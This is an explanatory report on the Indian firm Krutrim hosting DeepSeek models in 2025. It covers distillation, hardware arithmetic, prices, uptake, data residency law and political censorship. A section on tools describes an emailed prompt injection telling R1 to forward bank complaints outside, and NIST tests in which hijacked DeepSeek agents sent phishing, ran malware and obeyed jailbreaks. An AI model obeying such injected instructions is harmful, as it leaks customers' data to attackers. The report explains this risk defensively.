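# Krutrim's hosting of DeepSeek models on Indian servers in 2025

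## What Krutrim announced and which models it hosted

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company that builds language models and runs a cloud service selling computing power and access to models. On 31 January 2025 it began selling access to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, and ran them on servers in India. On 11 February it added the full version of R1, the model that had made DeepSeek famous a few weeks earlier. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. DeepSeek's models are "open-weight", which means it publishes these values, also called weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the models.

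### The companies and the model

Krutrim takes its name from a Sanskrit word for "artificial". According to Aryan, in *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim brings DeepSeek R1 to Indian developers*, Bhavish Aggarwal launched it in April 2023 with Krishnamurthy Venugopala Tenneti, a board member of the company that owns the ride-hailing firm Ola. Business Today's *'India can't be left behind...'* (2025) reports that Krutrim raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion in January 2024, becoming India's first AI "unicorn", though its models had also drawn criticism for inaccurate answers. Krutrim focuses on Indian languages and had also used foreign models for that work. NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers Using LLMs* describes Krutrim building a multilingual Indian model on Mistral NeMo 12B, which NVIDIA made with the French company Mistral AI.

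Aggarwal, who founded Ola and is Krutrim's public voice, also planned for Krutrim to work on AI chips and maps. On 4 February 2025, between the two DeepSeek announcements, Krutrim opened a research lab and announced a $230 million investment in equity and debt, with a commitment of $1.2 billion by the following year, according to AIwire's *Krutrim Secures $230M for AI Research in India, Launches New Frontier Lab* (2025). It also promised a cluster of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by March. Aggarwal wrote in February that Krutrim's own models were "nowhere close to global benchmarks yet".

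DeepSeek released V3, a large general model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days its app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app on Apple's App Store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $590 billion in market value. Upstox's *Indian cloud computing firm AceCloud to offer DeepSeek GenAI models* (2025) reports both events and DeepSeek's claim that it spent only $6 million on development. NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank, attributed part of DeepSeek's efficiency to a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only a small fraction of a model's parameters for any given task.

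R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before answering. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained it from V3's base version. The model produced sixteen attempts at each question, and simple rules checked the results, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against test cases. The training then favoured attempts that scored above the group's average. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils, this training alone raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1. One weakness directly relevant to an Indian host is that R1 works best in Chinese and English, and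 may reason and reply in English when the question is in another language.

### Hosting a model without its maker

Krutrim did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to host its models. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with the words "Distill & commercialize freely!" To sell access to R1, a company downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, loads them into its own chips' memory and connects them to software that accepts requests. When a customer sends text to the company's server, the chips there compute a reply and the server sends it back. DeepSeek takes no part in this and earns nothing from it. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and a company that sells this service is an inference provider.

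The summary at the top of Rediff Money's *Ola's Krutrim, AceCloud Host DeepSeek AI Platform in India* (2025) says Krutrim and a second cloud company, AceCloud, "partnered" with DeepSeek, which is wrong, or at least loose. The report below it, from the news agency PTI, describes hosting and mentions no agreement with DeepSeek. Most of the people quoted on the subject also say "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact, because DeepSeek released R1's code repository and weights under the MIT licence but did not publish its training data.

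### The two announcements

Aggarwal announced the service on X on 31 January, the day after India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken of hosting DeepSeek on Indian servers. He wrote that "India can't be left behind in AI" and that "our cloud now has DeepSeek models live, hosted on Indian servers". He called this a first step and said the prices were the lowest in the world. According to PTI, Krutrim's statement said it would offer five DeepSeek models, ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, at introductory prices for a month, and that hosting them in India would eliminate "data privacy and security concerns".

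The full R1, the model that had made headlines, is almost ten times as large as the biggest model PTI mentioned. Krutrim announced that it was hosting the full version eleven days later. Outlook Business' *India Can Use DeepSeek Model to Leapfrog AI Progress* quotes Aggarwal's post of 11 February. He distinguished the DeepSeek app, with which Indians "should be cautious", from the open model, which they could use "if securely deployed on Indian servers". He wrote that Krutrim "has deployed DeepSeek-R1 671B on H100s - first time anywhere in the world". The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. Krutrim would charge ₹1 per million tokens for the rest of February. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that providers count to bill for a model's use.

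### What the smaller "DeepSeek models" were

Alongside R1, DeepSeek had released six much smaller models, two based on Llama models from Meta in the United States and four on Qwen models from Alibaba in China. DeepSeek used R1 to assemble 800,000 samples of text and trained the smaller models further on them, a process known as distillation. This training adjusts a Llama model's weights so that its output resembles R1's, including the long written-out reasoning. The model keeps its original size and architecture and takes on none of R1's weights. NITI Aayog describes distillation as transferring knowledge from larger models to smaller ones, which is broadly fair but could easily lead a reader to think a distilled model is a shrunken R1.

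DeepSeek had a technical reason for training small models on R1's outputs. On its model card, the page that documents a release, DeepSeek reports that small models learned to reason better this way than when trained directly with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind R1.

Krutrim's online catalogue lists four of the six distilled models and an entry called simply "DeepSeek-R1". The table shows where each came from and the scores DeepSeek reported on AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

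| Model in Krutrim's catalogue | Starting point | Licence DeepSeek cites | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Meta) | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
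| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (DeepSeek) | MIT | 79.8% | 71.5% |

These were good models for their size. Even the smallest solved about half of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in DeepSeek's table. They were still clearly weaker than R1. A developer who read "DeepSeek models live" on 31 January and chose the 8-billion-parameter model was using a Meta model that DeepSeek had trained further.

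DeepSeek offers the whole R1 series under the MIT licence. Its model card notes, however, that the Qwen versions derive from models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and the Llama versions from models under Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licences. Meta's licences place more conditions on users than MIT or Apache 2.0 do. Krutrim therefore also had to comply with the terms of Meta, an American company, for two of the four distilled models it hosted.

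Reports conflict on which models went online on 31 January. PTI reported five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Press lists and Krutrim's catalogue both show the four distilled models plus "DeepSeek R1", but R1 has 671 billion parameters, far above PTI's range. No other R1 model fits that range, because DeepSeek released six distilled models and the two not listed have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The full R1 may have been on Krutrim's list from the start, and the company's statement may have given only the sizes of the distilled models. Alternatively, the fifth may have been an older DeepSeek model, or someone may have miscounted.

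Later documents do not establish which model was the fifth. The catalogue includes Meta's Llama 4, which Krutrim added in April 2025, so it shows the range after the February announcement. A PTI report of 8 April, carried by The Week (2025), also describes the later range. It puts Krutrim's DeepSeek models at "8 billion to 700 billion parameters", evidently rounding R1's size up. Aggarwal presented the deployment of the full R1 as news in his post of 11 February, which suggests that customers could not use it in January.

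### First in India?

Krutrim claimed on 31 January that it was the "first Indian AI company" to run DeepSeek's models on servers inside the country. PTI reported that evening that AceCloud had announced its hosting first, and the timestamps of news articles support this. Upstox's copy of the PTI story on AceCloud is timestamped 15:20, and Business Today published its article on Krutrim at 19:46. AceCloud was offering more than six DeepSeek models, from 7 billion parameters upwards.

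AceCloud made a similar claim, calling itself the "First Indian sovereign cloud provider" to offer the models. Both companies could be right if "AI company" and "cloud provider" are separate categories, though that reading is generous because the two firms sell much the same service. The timestamps date only the publicity, so they don't show whose servers were running first. The evidence supports only that AceCloud announced first and that Krutrim's claim depends on not counting AceCloud as an AI company.

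### R1 on H100s

Aggarwal's claim of 11 February was much bolder, and judging it takes some arithmetic. DeepSeek distributes R1 in a format that uses one byte for most of its parameters, so 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes of memory. A standard server holds eight H100s, and in its common version each H100 has 80 gigabytes:

671 billion parameters × 1 byte ≈ 671 GB

8 chips × 80 GB = 640 GB

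The weights alone exceed the server's memory by about 31 gigabytes. The actual shortfall is larger because the chips also need memory for intermediate results and the text of each conversation in progress. *How multi-node inference works for massive LLMs like DeepSeek-R1*, by the American inference provider Baseten, puts this extra need at hundreds of gigabytes.

R1's mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory needed to serve it. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token. But different tokens use different blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a busy server handles many requests at once, so all the experts have to be in memory. The distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters uses every parameter for every token, so it does more arithmetic per token than R1 but takes up about a tenth of the memory.

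A host with H100s therefore has two options. It can join two servers, which gives sixteen chips and 1,280 gigabytes. That leaves some 600 gigabytes free, but it requires a fast connection between the machines and software that divides the model across them. In Baseten's example each chip holds 16 of R1's 256 experts. Or the host can compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter the weights shrink to roughly 336 gigabytes and fit on one server with room to spare. (A host with different chips can avoid the choice: vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a set of instructions for a popular hosting program, has eight of Nvidia's larger H200s as the default.)

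Compression can go much further, but it reduces quality. In *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*, Daniel and Michael (2025) cut the full R1 to 131 gigabytes by storing most of the experts at about one and a half bits per parameter and keeping the more sensitive parts at higher precision. They tested compressed versions by asking each for a simple computer game three times and grading the code on ten criteria. The 131-gigabyte version scored 69%, and a 183-gigabyte version scored 92%. A version with every layer compressed equally to the smallest size scored zero. One game is a limited test, but it shows that two hosts can both offer "R1 671B" and deliver noticeably different models.

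Daniel and Michael published that work on 27 January, fifteen days before Aggarwal's post. They wrote that the smallest version should fit on two H100s, where it produced around 140 tokens per second. This was the 671-billion-parameter R1 running on H100s, though heavily compressed, so the claim "first time anywhere in the world" is false if taken literally.

Aggarwal may have meant only a commercial service, or only the model at its published precision. The evidence against those narrower claims is circumstantial. Together AI (2025), an American provider, was selling access to the full R1 by 31 January, and Business Today dates Microsoft's announcement that it would host DeepSeek to 30 January, but neither company named its chips. The nearest match was in India, where Yotta (2025), a Mumbai data-centre company, launched a chatbot on 4 February that was based on DeepSeek's open model and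 ran on 128 H100s. Yotta did not state the model's size, but 128 chips would be enough for eight uncompressed copies of R1 at sixteen chips each.

Krutrim's claim to have been first is hard to believe, even though no dated record shows an uncompressed R1 on H100s before 11 February. R1's weights had been public for three weeks, large cloud companies had rushed to offer the model, and the H100 was a common chip for running such models. Aggarwal gave no evidence for the claim, and neither did the Indian outlets that repeated it, including LatestLY in *Bhavish Aggarwal Announces Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 on Krutrim Cloud* (2025).

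He also did not say how Krutrim had made the model fit. His post gives neither the number of chips nor the level of precision, and Krutrim does not appear to have disclosed either since. A developer paying ₹1 per million tokens that February could not tell from the announcement whether the model was R1 as DeepSeek released it or a compressed copy.

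## Prices, access and what became of the offer

Developers reached these models through AI Studio, the part of Krutrim's cloud that sells access to models. Krutrim's customer guide, *Model Catalogue*, describes how this works. A developer picks a model from a list showing its maker and price, then opens its page, which has three tabs. The first is a "playground" for typing a prompt and reading the reply. The second has starter code with the model's name filled in. The developer copies the code and adds a secret key, which ties each request to a paying account, and the program can then send text to Krutrim's servers. The third tab covers the model's design, test scores and licence. The current version of the guide dates from 2026, so the screens may have looked different in February 2025.

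Krutrim charges by usage. According to its *Billing for AI Studio*, each model has its own rate in rupees, usually per million tokens, and current prices appear only in the console, which customers see after logging in. Customers can instead rent a dedicated H100 by the hour, which Krutrim's *AI Studio* recommends for services that must always be available.

### What Krutrim charged

The first five models cost ₹10 to ₹60 per million tokens for one month, according to the PTI report in Rediff Money. PTI did not give each model's price. The ₹1 price for the full R1 was then available for eighteen days, until the end of February.

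Aryan compared that price with Krutrim's existing prices of ₹16.60 for Meta's Llama-3-8B and ₹66.40 for Google's Gemma-27B. R1, the largest model on the service, therefore cost about a sixteenth as much as Llama-3-8B, one of the smallest. R1 has 84 times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, and although it uses only 37 billion of them per token, it still requires four to five times as much arithmetic.

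A later price list from Krutrim shows R1 at ₹11 and the distilled models at ₹3 (Llama-8B), ₹10 (Qwen-14B and Llama-70B) and ₹15 (Qwen-32B). The list dates from April 2025 at the earliest and was still online in June 2026, with an asterisk marking all five DeepSeek prices as introductory and valid for a month from launch. Either Krutrim had kept the launch prices for over a year or it had not updated the page.

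These prices have little to do with what the models cost to run. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen is priced higher than the full R1. On the same list, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is ₹73, about seven times the ₹10 Krutrim charged for DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The two models have the same size and architecture, so each token costs the host the same to run.

Krutrim seems to have converted the older prices from round dollar amounts, since at ₹83 to the dollar, ₹16.60 is exactly $0.20 and ₹66.40 is exactly $0.80. It seems to have set the DeepSeek prices directly in rupees, as launch offers.

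### "Lowest in the world"

DeepSeek also sold R1 through its own API, so its prices are the obvious comparison for Krutrim's. Indian press reports gave DeepSeek's input price sometimes as ₹12 per million tokens and sometimes as $0.55, or about ₹47. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for new input and $0.14 for cached input, meaning text it had recently processed and whose intermediate results it had kept. The lower rate applies, for example, to long instructions that a chatbot sends with every question. At ₹86 to the dollar, $0.14 is ₹12.04, so the ₹12 in the press was almost certainly the cached rate, which was about a quarter of the price for new input.

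The exchange rate of ₹86 to the dollar is an assumption, but a safe one. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* puts Krutrim's early-2025 investment at ₹2,000 crore (₹20 billion), and AIwire reported it as $230 million, which implies a rate of about ₹87.

Output cost far more, at $2.19 per million tokens, and R1 produces a lot of it. According to a copy of DeepSeek's pricing notes in Apidog's *Models & Pricing* (2025), the reasoning R1 writes before its answer counts as output and is charged at the same rate. DeepSeek offered a discount until 8 February, but it did not apply to R1.

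Suppose a developer sends 10 million tokens of new input and receives 5 million tokens of output. DeepSeek's bill would be:

10 × $0.55 + 5 × $2.19 = $16.45 ≈ ₹1,415

Krutrim published one rate per model, with no separate figures for input and output. Its billing guide mentions input tokens and output tokens as different "billing modes", so a rate might have applied to only one of them. The table applies each rate to both, which is the simpler reading.

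| Offer | Price per million tokens | Bill for 10 million in, 5 million out |
|---|---|---|
| Krutrim, full R1, February 2025 | ₹1 | ₹15 |
| Krutrim, distilled Llama-8B, later list | ₹3 | ₹45 |
| Krutrim, cheapest of the first models | ₹10 | ₹150 |
| Krutrim, full R1, later list | ₹11 | ₹165 |
| Krutrim, distilled Qwen-32B, later list | ₹15 | ₹225 |
| Krutrim, Llama-3-8B | ₹16.60 | ₹249 |
| Krutrim, dearest of the first models | ₹60 | ₹900 |
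| DeepSeek, R1, all input cached | ₹12 in, ₹188 out | ₹1,062 |
| DeepSeek, R1, no input cached | ₹47 in, ₹188 out | ₹1,415 |

For the full R1, the developer's bill is 94 times smaller with Krutrim than with DeepSeek at the ₹1 price, and more than eight times smaller at ₹11. Even the ₹11 price is below DeepSeek's cached rate.

Aggarwal made the "lowest in the world" claim on 31 January, eleven days before he announced the ₹1 price. The models PTI described that day were distilled models much smaller than R1. DeepSeek's API offered only V3 and R1, so DeepSeek had no price for the distilled models to compare with Krutrim's. Testing the claim would require the prices of every other company hosting them, and Aggarwal's post, as PTI quoted it, named no competitor. The claim looks weak at the top of Krutrim's price range, because a developer paying ₹60 for a distilled model would have paid less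 for R1 itself from DeepSeek on any job where output made up less than about 9% of the tokens, such as sorting long documents into categories. On most reasoning tasks the output share is higher, and Krutrim would have been cheaper.

### What R1 costs to serve

DeepSeek published figures at the start of March 2025 that can be used to estimate what R1 cost to run. They cover 24 hours of its online service for V3 and R1, which have the same architecture. The Decoder reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in that time. The service ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gives the day's cost as $87,072, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That works out to 43,536 chip-hours, or about 1,800 chips running all day.

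DeepSeek also gave the average speed of a server with eight chips: about 73,700 tokens a second when reading input and 14,800 when writing output. At $2 per chip, such a server costs $16 an hour, so:

Input: 73,700 × 3,600 ≈ 265 million tokens an hour, or $0.06 per million

Output: 14,800 × 3,600 ≈ 53 million tokens an hour, or $0.30 per million

As a check on the method, multiplying these figures by the day's token counts gives almost exactly DeepSeek's total. At those rates, the developer's 15 million tokens would have cost about $2.10, or ₹181, to process. Krutrim would have collected ₹15 for them at the February price, roughly 8% of the cost. At ₹11 per million, it would have collected ₹165 and come close to breaking even.

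DeepSeek's own prices left plenty of room for a cheaper rival. Had it charged R1's rates for every token that day, it would have taken in $562,027, a profit of 545% over the cost of the chips. Its real revenue was much lower because, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* explains, V3 cost less, the website and app were free, and prices were discounted at night. The calculation also leaves out staff and the cost of developing the models, which a company hosting someone else's weights largely avoids. An Indian host could therefore plausibly sell R1 well below DeepSeek's price and still cover the cost of its chips, though it could not do so at ₹1.

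Krutrim's costs were probably higher than this estimate. DeepSeek had cached results for 56.3% of its input, and without them the input cost could rise to about $0.14 per million tokens. DeepSeek also had enough traffic to keep hundreds of servers busy, and at night it moved idle ones to research and training. A new service with few customers has to pay for its chips even when they are idle. The assumed chip price of $2 an hour, or ₹172, is reasonable for Krutrim, which in 2026 was renting out single H100s at ₹213 an hour on demand or ₹173 on a one-year contract. Krutrim presumably paid less than it charged others, and a compressed R1 would have needed fewer chips, but neither saving would have cut costs by close to a factor of ten.

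The ₹1 price was therefore a promotion, and probably a cheap one. An uncompressed R1 needs sixteen H100s, which would cost about ₹12 lakh (₹1.2 million), or $14,000, to rent for eighteen days at ₹173 per GPU per hour. Krutrim would have had to process 1.2 trillion tokens at ₹1 per million to earn that back. But $14,000 is a small marketing budget for advertising one of the most talked-about models at a price no competitor would want to match.

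### How developers received it

Krutrim does not appear to have published usage figures for its DeepSeek models. The evidence on uptake covers its products more broadly and is mostly unfavourable. In June 2025 the Economic Times reported that Krutrim's language models and cloud products had met a "tepid response" from the industry. According to *Krutrim's Layoffs Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch* (Bhushan, 2025), the newspaper attributed this to poor documentation and a lack of technical maturity. Some companies had switched to Amazon and other established providers, and Krutrim promised improvements.

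Outlook Business found similar trouble inside the company in early 2026. Former staff said that getting access to an internal API, a job of five or ten minutes, could take almost a month because few people knew where anything was or who owned it. One developer spent weeks working out which APIs still worked. A senior executive who had left the cloud business said Aggarwal wanted to build in six months what had taken Amazon's cloud about 25 years. The magazine also reported that Krutrim's cloud had no significant external customers and that much of its revenue came from other Ola companies. Many of these accounts are anonymous and come from people who had left, and Ola declined to comment. But they fit the complaints from outside the company, and Business Today (2026) also wrote in February that Krutrim's products had yet to be widely adopted.

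If the cloud as a whole had hardly any outside customers, its DeepSeek models can't have had many either, at least not large ones. Price clearly didn't keep them away. In the worked example, moving from DeepSeek to Krutrim at ₹1 saves ₹1,400, or about $16, but an engineer losing an afternoon to a badly documented API costs the employer more than that. The offers also lasted only a month, with no published price for afterwards, which gave businesses little reason to build products on them.

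There was demand for DeepSeek on Indian servers by late 2026. The Bangalore startup Sarvam opened a similar service that November and said it was already processing over 450 billion tokens a day on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). That is more than half of what DeepSeek said its whole online service handled on one day in 2025. The figure is Sarvam's own and comes from a time when people used AI far more heavily, so it does not prove that Krutrim could have found such customers in February 2025. But it makes a lack of interest in the models a less likely reason for the weak response to Krutrim's offer.

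### The catalogue in December 2026

By 4 December 2026 the catalogue in Krutrim's documentation no longer included any DeepSeek model. It listed eight models:

- two from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b
- three versions of Google's Gemma 4
- two from Alibaba's Qwen series, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B
- GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.ai, another Chinese company

The list is still headed "July 2025", but that date must be wrong because the list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and several newer models. The list may also be incomplete, because Krutrim refers customers to the console for the current range.

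Krutrim does not seem to have dropped DeepSeek because it was Chinese, since three of the eight models on its list are too. Ordinary turnover is a likelier explanation, as the Llama models and Krutrim's own Spectre have also gone from the list. Size may have mattered. The largest model whose name states its size has 120 billion parameters, less than a fifth of R1's, so it needs far less hardware to keep online.

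Krutrim does not appear to have announced the withdrawal, and the date is unknown. The price list with R1 at ₹11 was still up in June 2026, which would put the removal in the second half of that year if the list was accurate. But the page was still showing one-month launch prices more than a year later, so it is poor evidence of what customers could use.

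## What keeping the data in India protects

Krutrim claimed in its launch statement, carried by Rediff Money, that Indian hosting meant "eliminating data privacy and security concerns". Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had made a similar but more careful argument the day before, when he told reporters that DeepSeek would go onto Indian servers after security checks (Patel, 2025, *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says*). Both were concerned about DeepSeek's own app, which sends what people type to China. Indian hosting solves that problem, but customers then have to trust Krutrim instead of DeepSeek, and the model still behaves as it was trained to.

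### One prompt, two routes

If an employee of an Indian bank pastes a customer's complaint into DeepSeek's app for help answering it, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, along with any name and account number it contains. WLS-AM reported that DeepSeek's privacy policy in early 2025 allowed it to collect a user's "prompt, uploaded files, feedback, chat history", and BGR found that the company could keep this material "as long as necessary". Other companies in DeepSeek's corporate group also had access, for purposes that included research and content moderation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*.

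DeepSeek and its affiliates could therefore read the complaint, and the Chinese authorities could demand it. Mashable notes that Chinese law requires technology companies to cooperate with national intelligence work. Mainland Chinese law also governed DeepSeek's terms of service, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*, so an Indian bank would have little practical recourse. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found disguised code in the website's login page that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States.

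If the bank's software sends the same complaint to Krutrim, DeepSeek receives nothing, so the Chinese authorities cannot get the text by ordering DeepSeek to hand it over.

Krutrim can still read the data it hosts. Krutrim's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), probably still in force in early 2025, allowed the company to "access all of Customer's data and applications" to fix an incident. Customers also gave Krutrim a licence to copy, modify and publish their data, but only to operate the service, and Krutrim promised not to give third parties access. The document also mentions "Clever Cloud's services", a reference to a French hosting company, so Krutrim had probably adapted another firm's terms without reading them closely.

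Indian authorities could also obtain the complaint. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order a company to hand over or decrypt information on its computers, on grounds such as national security or a criminal investigation. The version of Krutrim's *Privacy Policy* that was online in both July 2024 and September 2025 allowed the company to disclose personal information to the authorities when the law required it, or when the company "otherwise" believed it necessary. The policy also said that Krutrim kept sign-up details, such as names and phone numbers, on servers "in India and abroad", so "hosted on Indian servers" did not cover everything a customer handed over.

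This is still a large improvement for the bank. The complaint stays with a company under the jurisdiction of Indian courts, and the bank is already subject to the Indian government's powers.

### Why weights cannot send data home

The weights of a downloaded model are a file of numbers, so they can't by themselves secretly send data to the model's maker, which is a common worry about Chinese models. To produce a reply, the hosting program turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and gets a probability for each possible next token. It picks one and repeats the process. Nothing in that calculation opens a network connection.

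The software used to run the model weights can send data off the server. A hosting program may log every request or send usage reports to its developer, and some models come with extra code that the host has to run. Krutrim's engineers can inspect that code and block the server's outgoing connections as part of ordinary security work.

Tools are harder to secure. Developers often build "agents", programs that let a model read email, search files or run commands. The model only writes text, but the program treats some of that text as instructions and carries them out. Suppose the bank lets R1 read incoming email and send replies. An attacker could send the bank an email with a line telling R1 to forward the last fifty complaints to an outside address. If R1 obeys and writes the command, the bank's program sends the data, possibly out of India, even though the model stays on Krutrim's server.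 Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested three of them in 2025: R1, its May update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. Testers also used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's training. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

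Krutrim's catalogue listed the model simply as "DeepSeek-R1". NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three models, so the R1 of January 2025 was presumably no more secure. The twelvefold gap is too large to attribute to tone, although NIST's announcement is openly political, with the US commerce secretary declaring in it that "American AI dominates", and compares DeepSeek with some newer American models. Anyone building an agent on R1 had to limit what its tools could do, wherever the server was located.

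### Trust in the host

In its 2024 terms, Krutrim promised multi-factor login, restricted permissions, a logging process and periodic security reviews. The terms did not specify whether Krutrim logged the text of prompts or how long it kept them, and they did not commit it to telling customers about a breach. They also capped Krutrim's liability at what the customer had paid for the service in the previous calendar month. A developer who put 100 million tokens through R1 at the February price paid ₹100. If those prompts had leaked in March, Krutrim would have owed at most ₹100, as far as the law allows such a cap.

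Krutrim has since improved its terms. Under its *Terms and Conditions* (2026), updated on 12 November, Krutrim may look at customer data for support only as far as necessary, and it must report breaches "without undue delay". The current *Privacy Policy* counts prompts and replies as customer data and bars Krutrim from training general-purpose models on them unless the customer agrees in writing or the contract allows it. The terms are looser, restricting training only when the data contains personal data and the purpose is unrelated to providing or improving the service. The policy gives the contract priority where the two conflict, so a prompt containing proprietary code may have less protection than the policy suggests. Neither document sets a fixed retention period for prompts.

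Krutrim's homepage, *India's AI-First Cloud Platform*, advertises "Data stays in India", but under the company's new November terms, "certain models" run in the United States and Canada. Krutrim sends prompts for those models there and leaves customers to work out whether this breaks any residency rules they are under. DeepSeek's models had gone from Krutrim's documentation by early December, so the clause is no evidence about where R1 ran in February 2025. Because the terms don't name the models that run abroad, a customer today has to ask about each model separately.

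The homepage also lists several security certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, which is strictly an auditor's report on a company's controls. Krutrim claims both a Type I report, which covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report, which covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An outside audit offers some assurance, but Krutrim gives no auditor, dates or list of services covered, so a customer can't tell from the page whether the audits included AI Studio, let alone whether they did so in February 2025. A SOC 2 report also doesn't by itself require a host to delete prompts or stop engineers from reading them.

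Krutrim's *DPDP Compliance* describes a login service that uses short-lived access tokens and encrypted connections, and stores personal data in Hyderabad with a standby in Bengaluru. Krutrim does not appear to have published an equivalent account for AI Studio.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in their November 2026 essay, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, that customers of other Indian hosts are in much the same position. They argue that India has no mature security standard for inference providers and too few products that check them independently. They cite underground markets where sellers now offer prompts, reasoning traces and replies from inference providers, reportedly for around $1,000 per terabyte. The data can include access keys for code repositories and the internet addresses of core banking systems.

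The essay names no provider that lost data, so it doesn't show that any Indian host, including Krutrim, has leaked any. Krutrim claims to meet general standards such as ISO 27001, but customers lack an agreed test for questions specific to model hosting, such as whether a host that promises to keep no prompts really keeps none. This gap matters more with a reasoning model like R1, which often repeats details from the prompt while working out its answer. A log of its output can therefore expose the bank's customer even if the host never stored the original complaint.

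### What Indian law requires

AceCloud, the other Indian host that launched on 31 January, told PTI that its data would stay in India "in line with the country's data protection requirements", but no general Indian law required data to stay in the country. Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the Act was not yet in force, and the government had published only draft rules. The older law, section 43A of the Information Technology Act with rules from 2011, required reasonable security for sensitive data such as passwords, financial details and health records. It let companies send such data abroad if the recipient protected it equally well and either the person had consented or a contract made the transfer necessary. Some industries had stricter rules. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, has required payment companies to store payment data only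 in India since 2018.

The 2023 Act is fairly permissive too. Section 16 allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them to a particular country. The final rules of November 2025 let the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or bodies under its control. The rules also let it require "significant data fiduciaries", organisations whose data use carries the most risk, to keep specified data in India. The government could use these powers to restrict transfers to DeepSeek.

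Most of these duties have not started yet. Under the timetable issued with the rules, the provisions setting up a Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025. The start date for the provisions on consent managers, services that let people control their permissions, is November 2026. The main duties, which cover consent, security, breach reporting, erasure and transfers abroad, start in May 2027. Section 43A remains in force until then.

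Once the main duties start, much of the legal risk will fall on Krutrim's customers. Under the Act, an organisation that decides how to use personal data is responsible for the companies it hires to process it. In the 2026 terms, Krutrim describes itself as only a processor of what customers submit. If the bank's complaints leaked from Krutrim because of poor safeguards, the Board could fine the bank up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion). The terms limit Krutrim's liability to three months of fees.

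### Political answers in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's app became notorious in India for its answers about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. An Indian MP complained that the app confirmed Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh as parts of India but replied to the same question about Arunachal, "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope." Much of this behaviour comes from the app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek runs filters on its servers that monitor prompts and replies and interrupt or overwrite sensitive ones. The filters are not included when a company downloads the model's weights.

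In January 2025, Meenakshi Lekhi, a politician from the ruling BJP, posted a screenshot in which "DeepSeek-R1" called Arunachal an "integral and inalienable part" of India, but the app refused to answer when The Telegraph Online (2025) tried it. The difference may be because Lekhi used a copy on another company's servers. This is a guess, because no published test of the downloaded weights on Arunachal seems to exist.

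Researchers have tested the weights thoroughly on Chinese politics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compiled 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. An OpenAI model had also refused about 83% of the prompts in an earlier test set on the subject, so they needed to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

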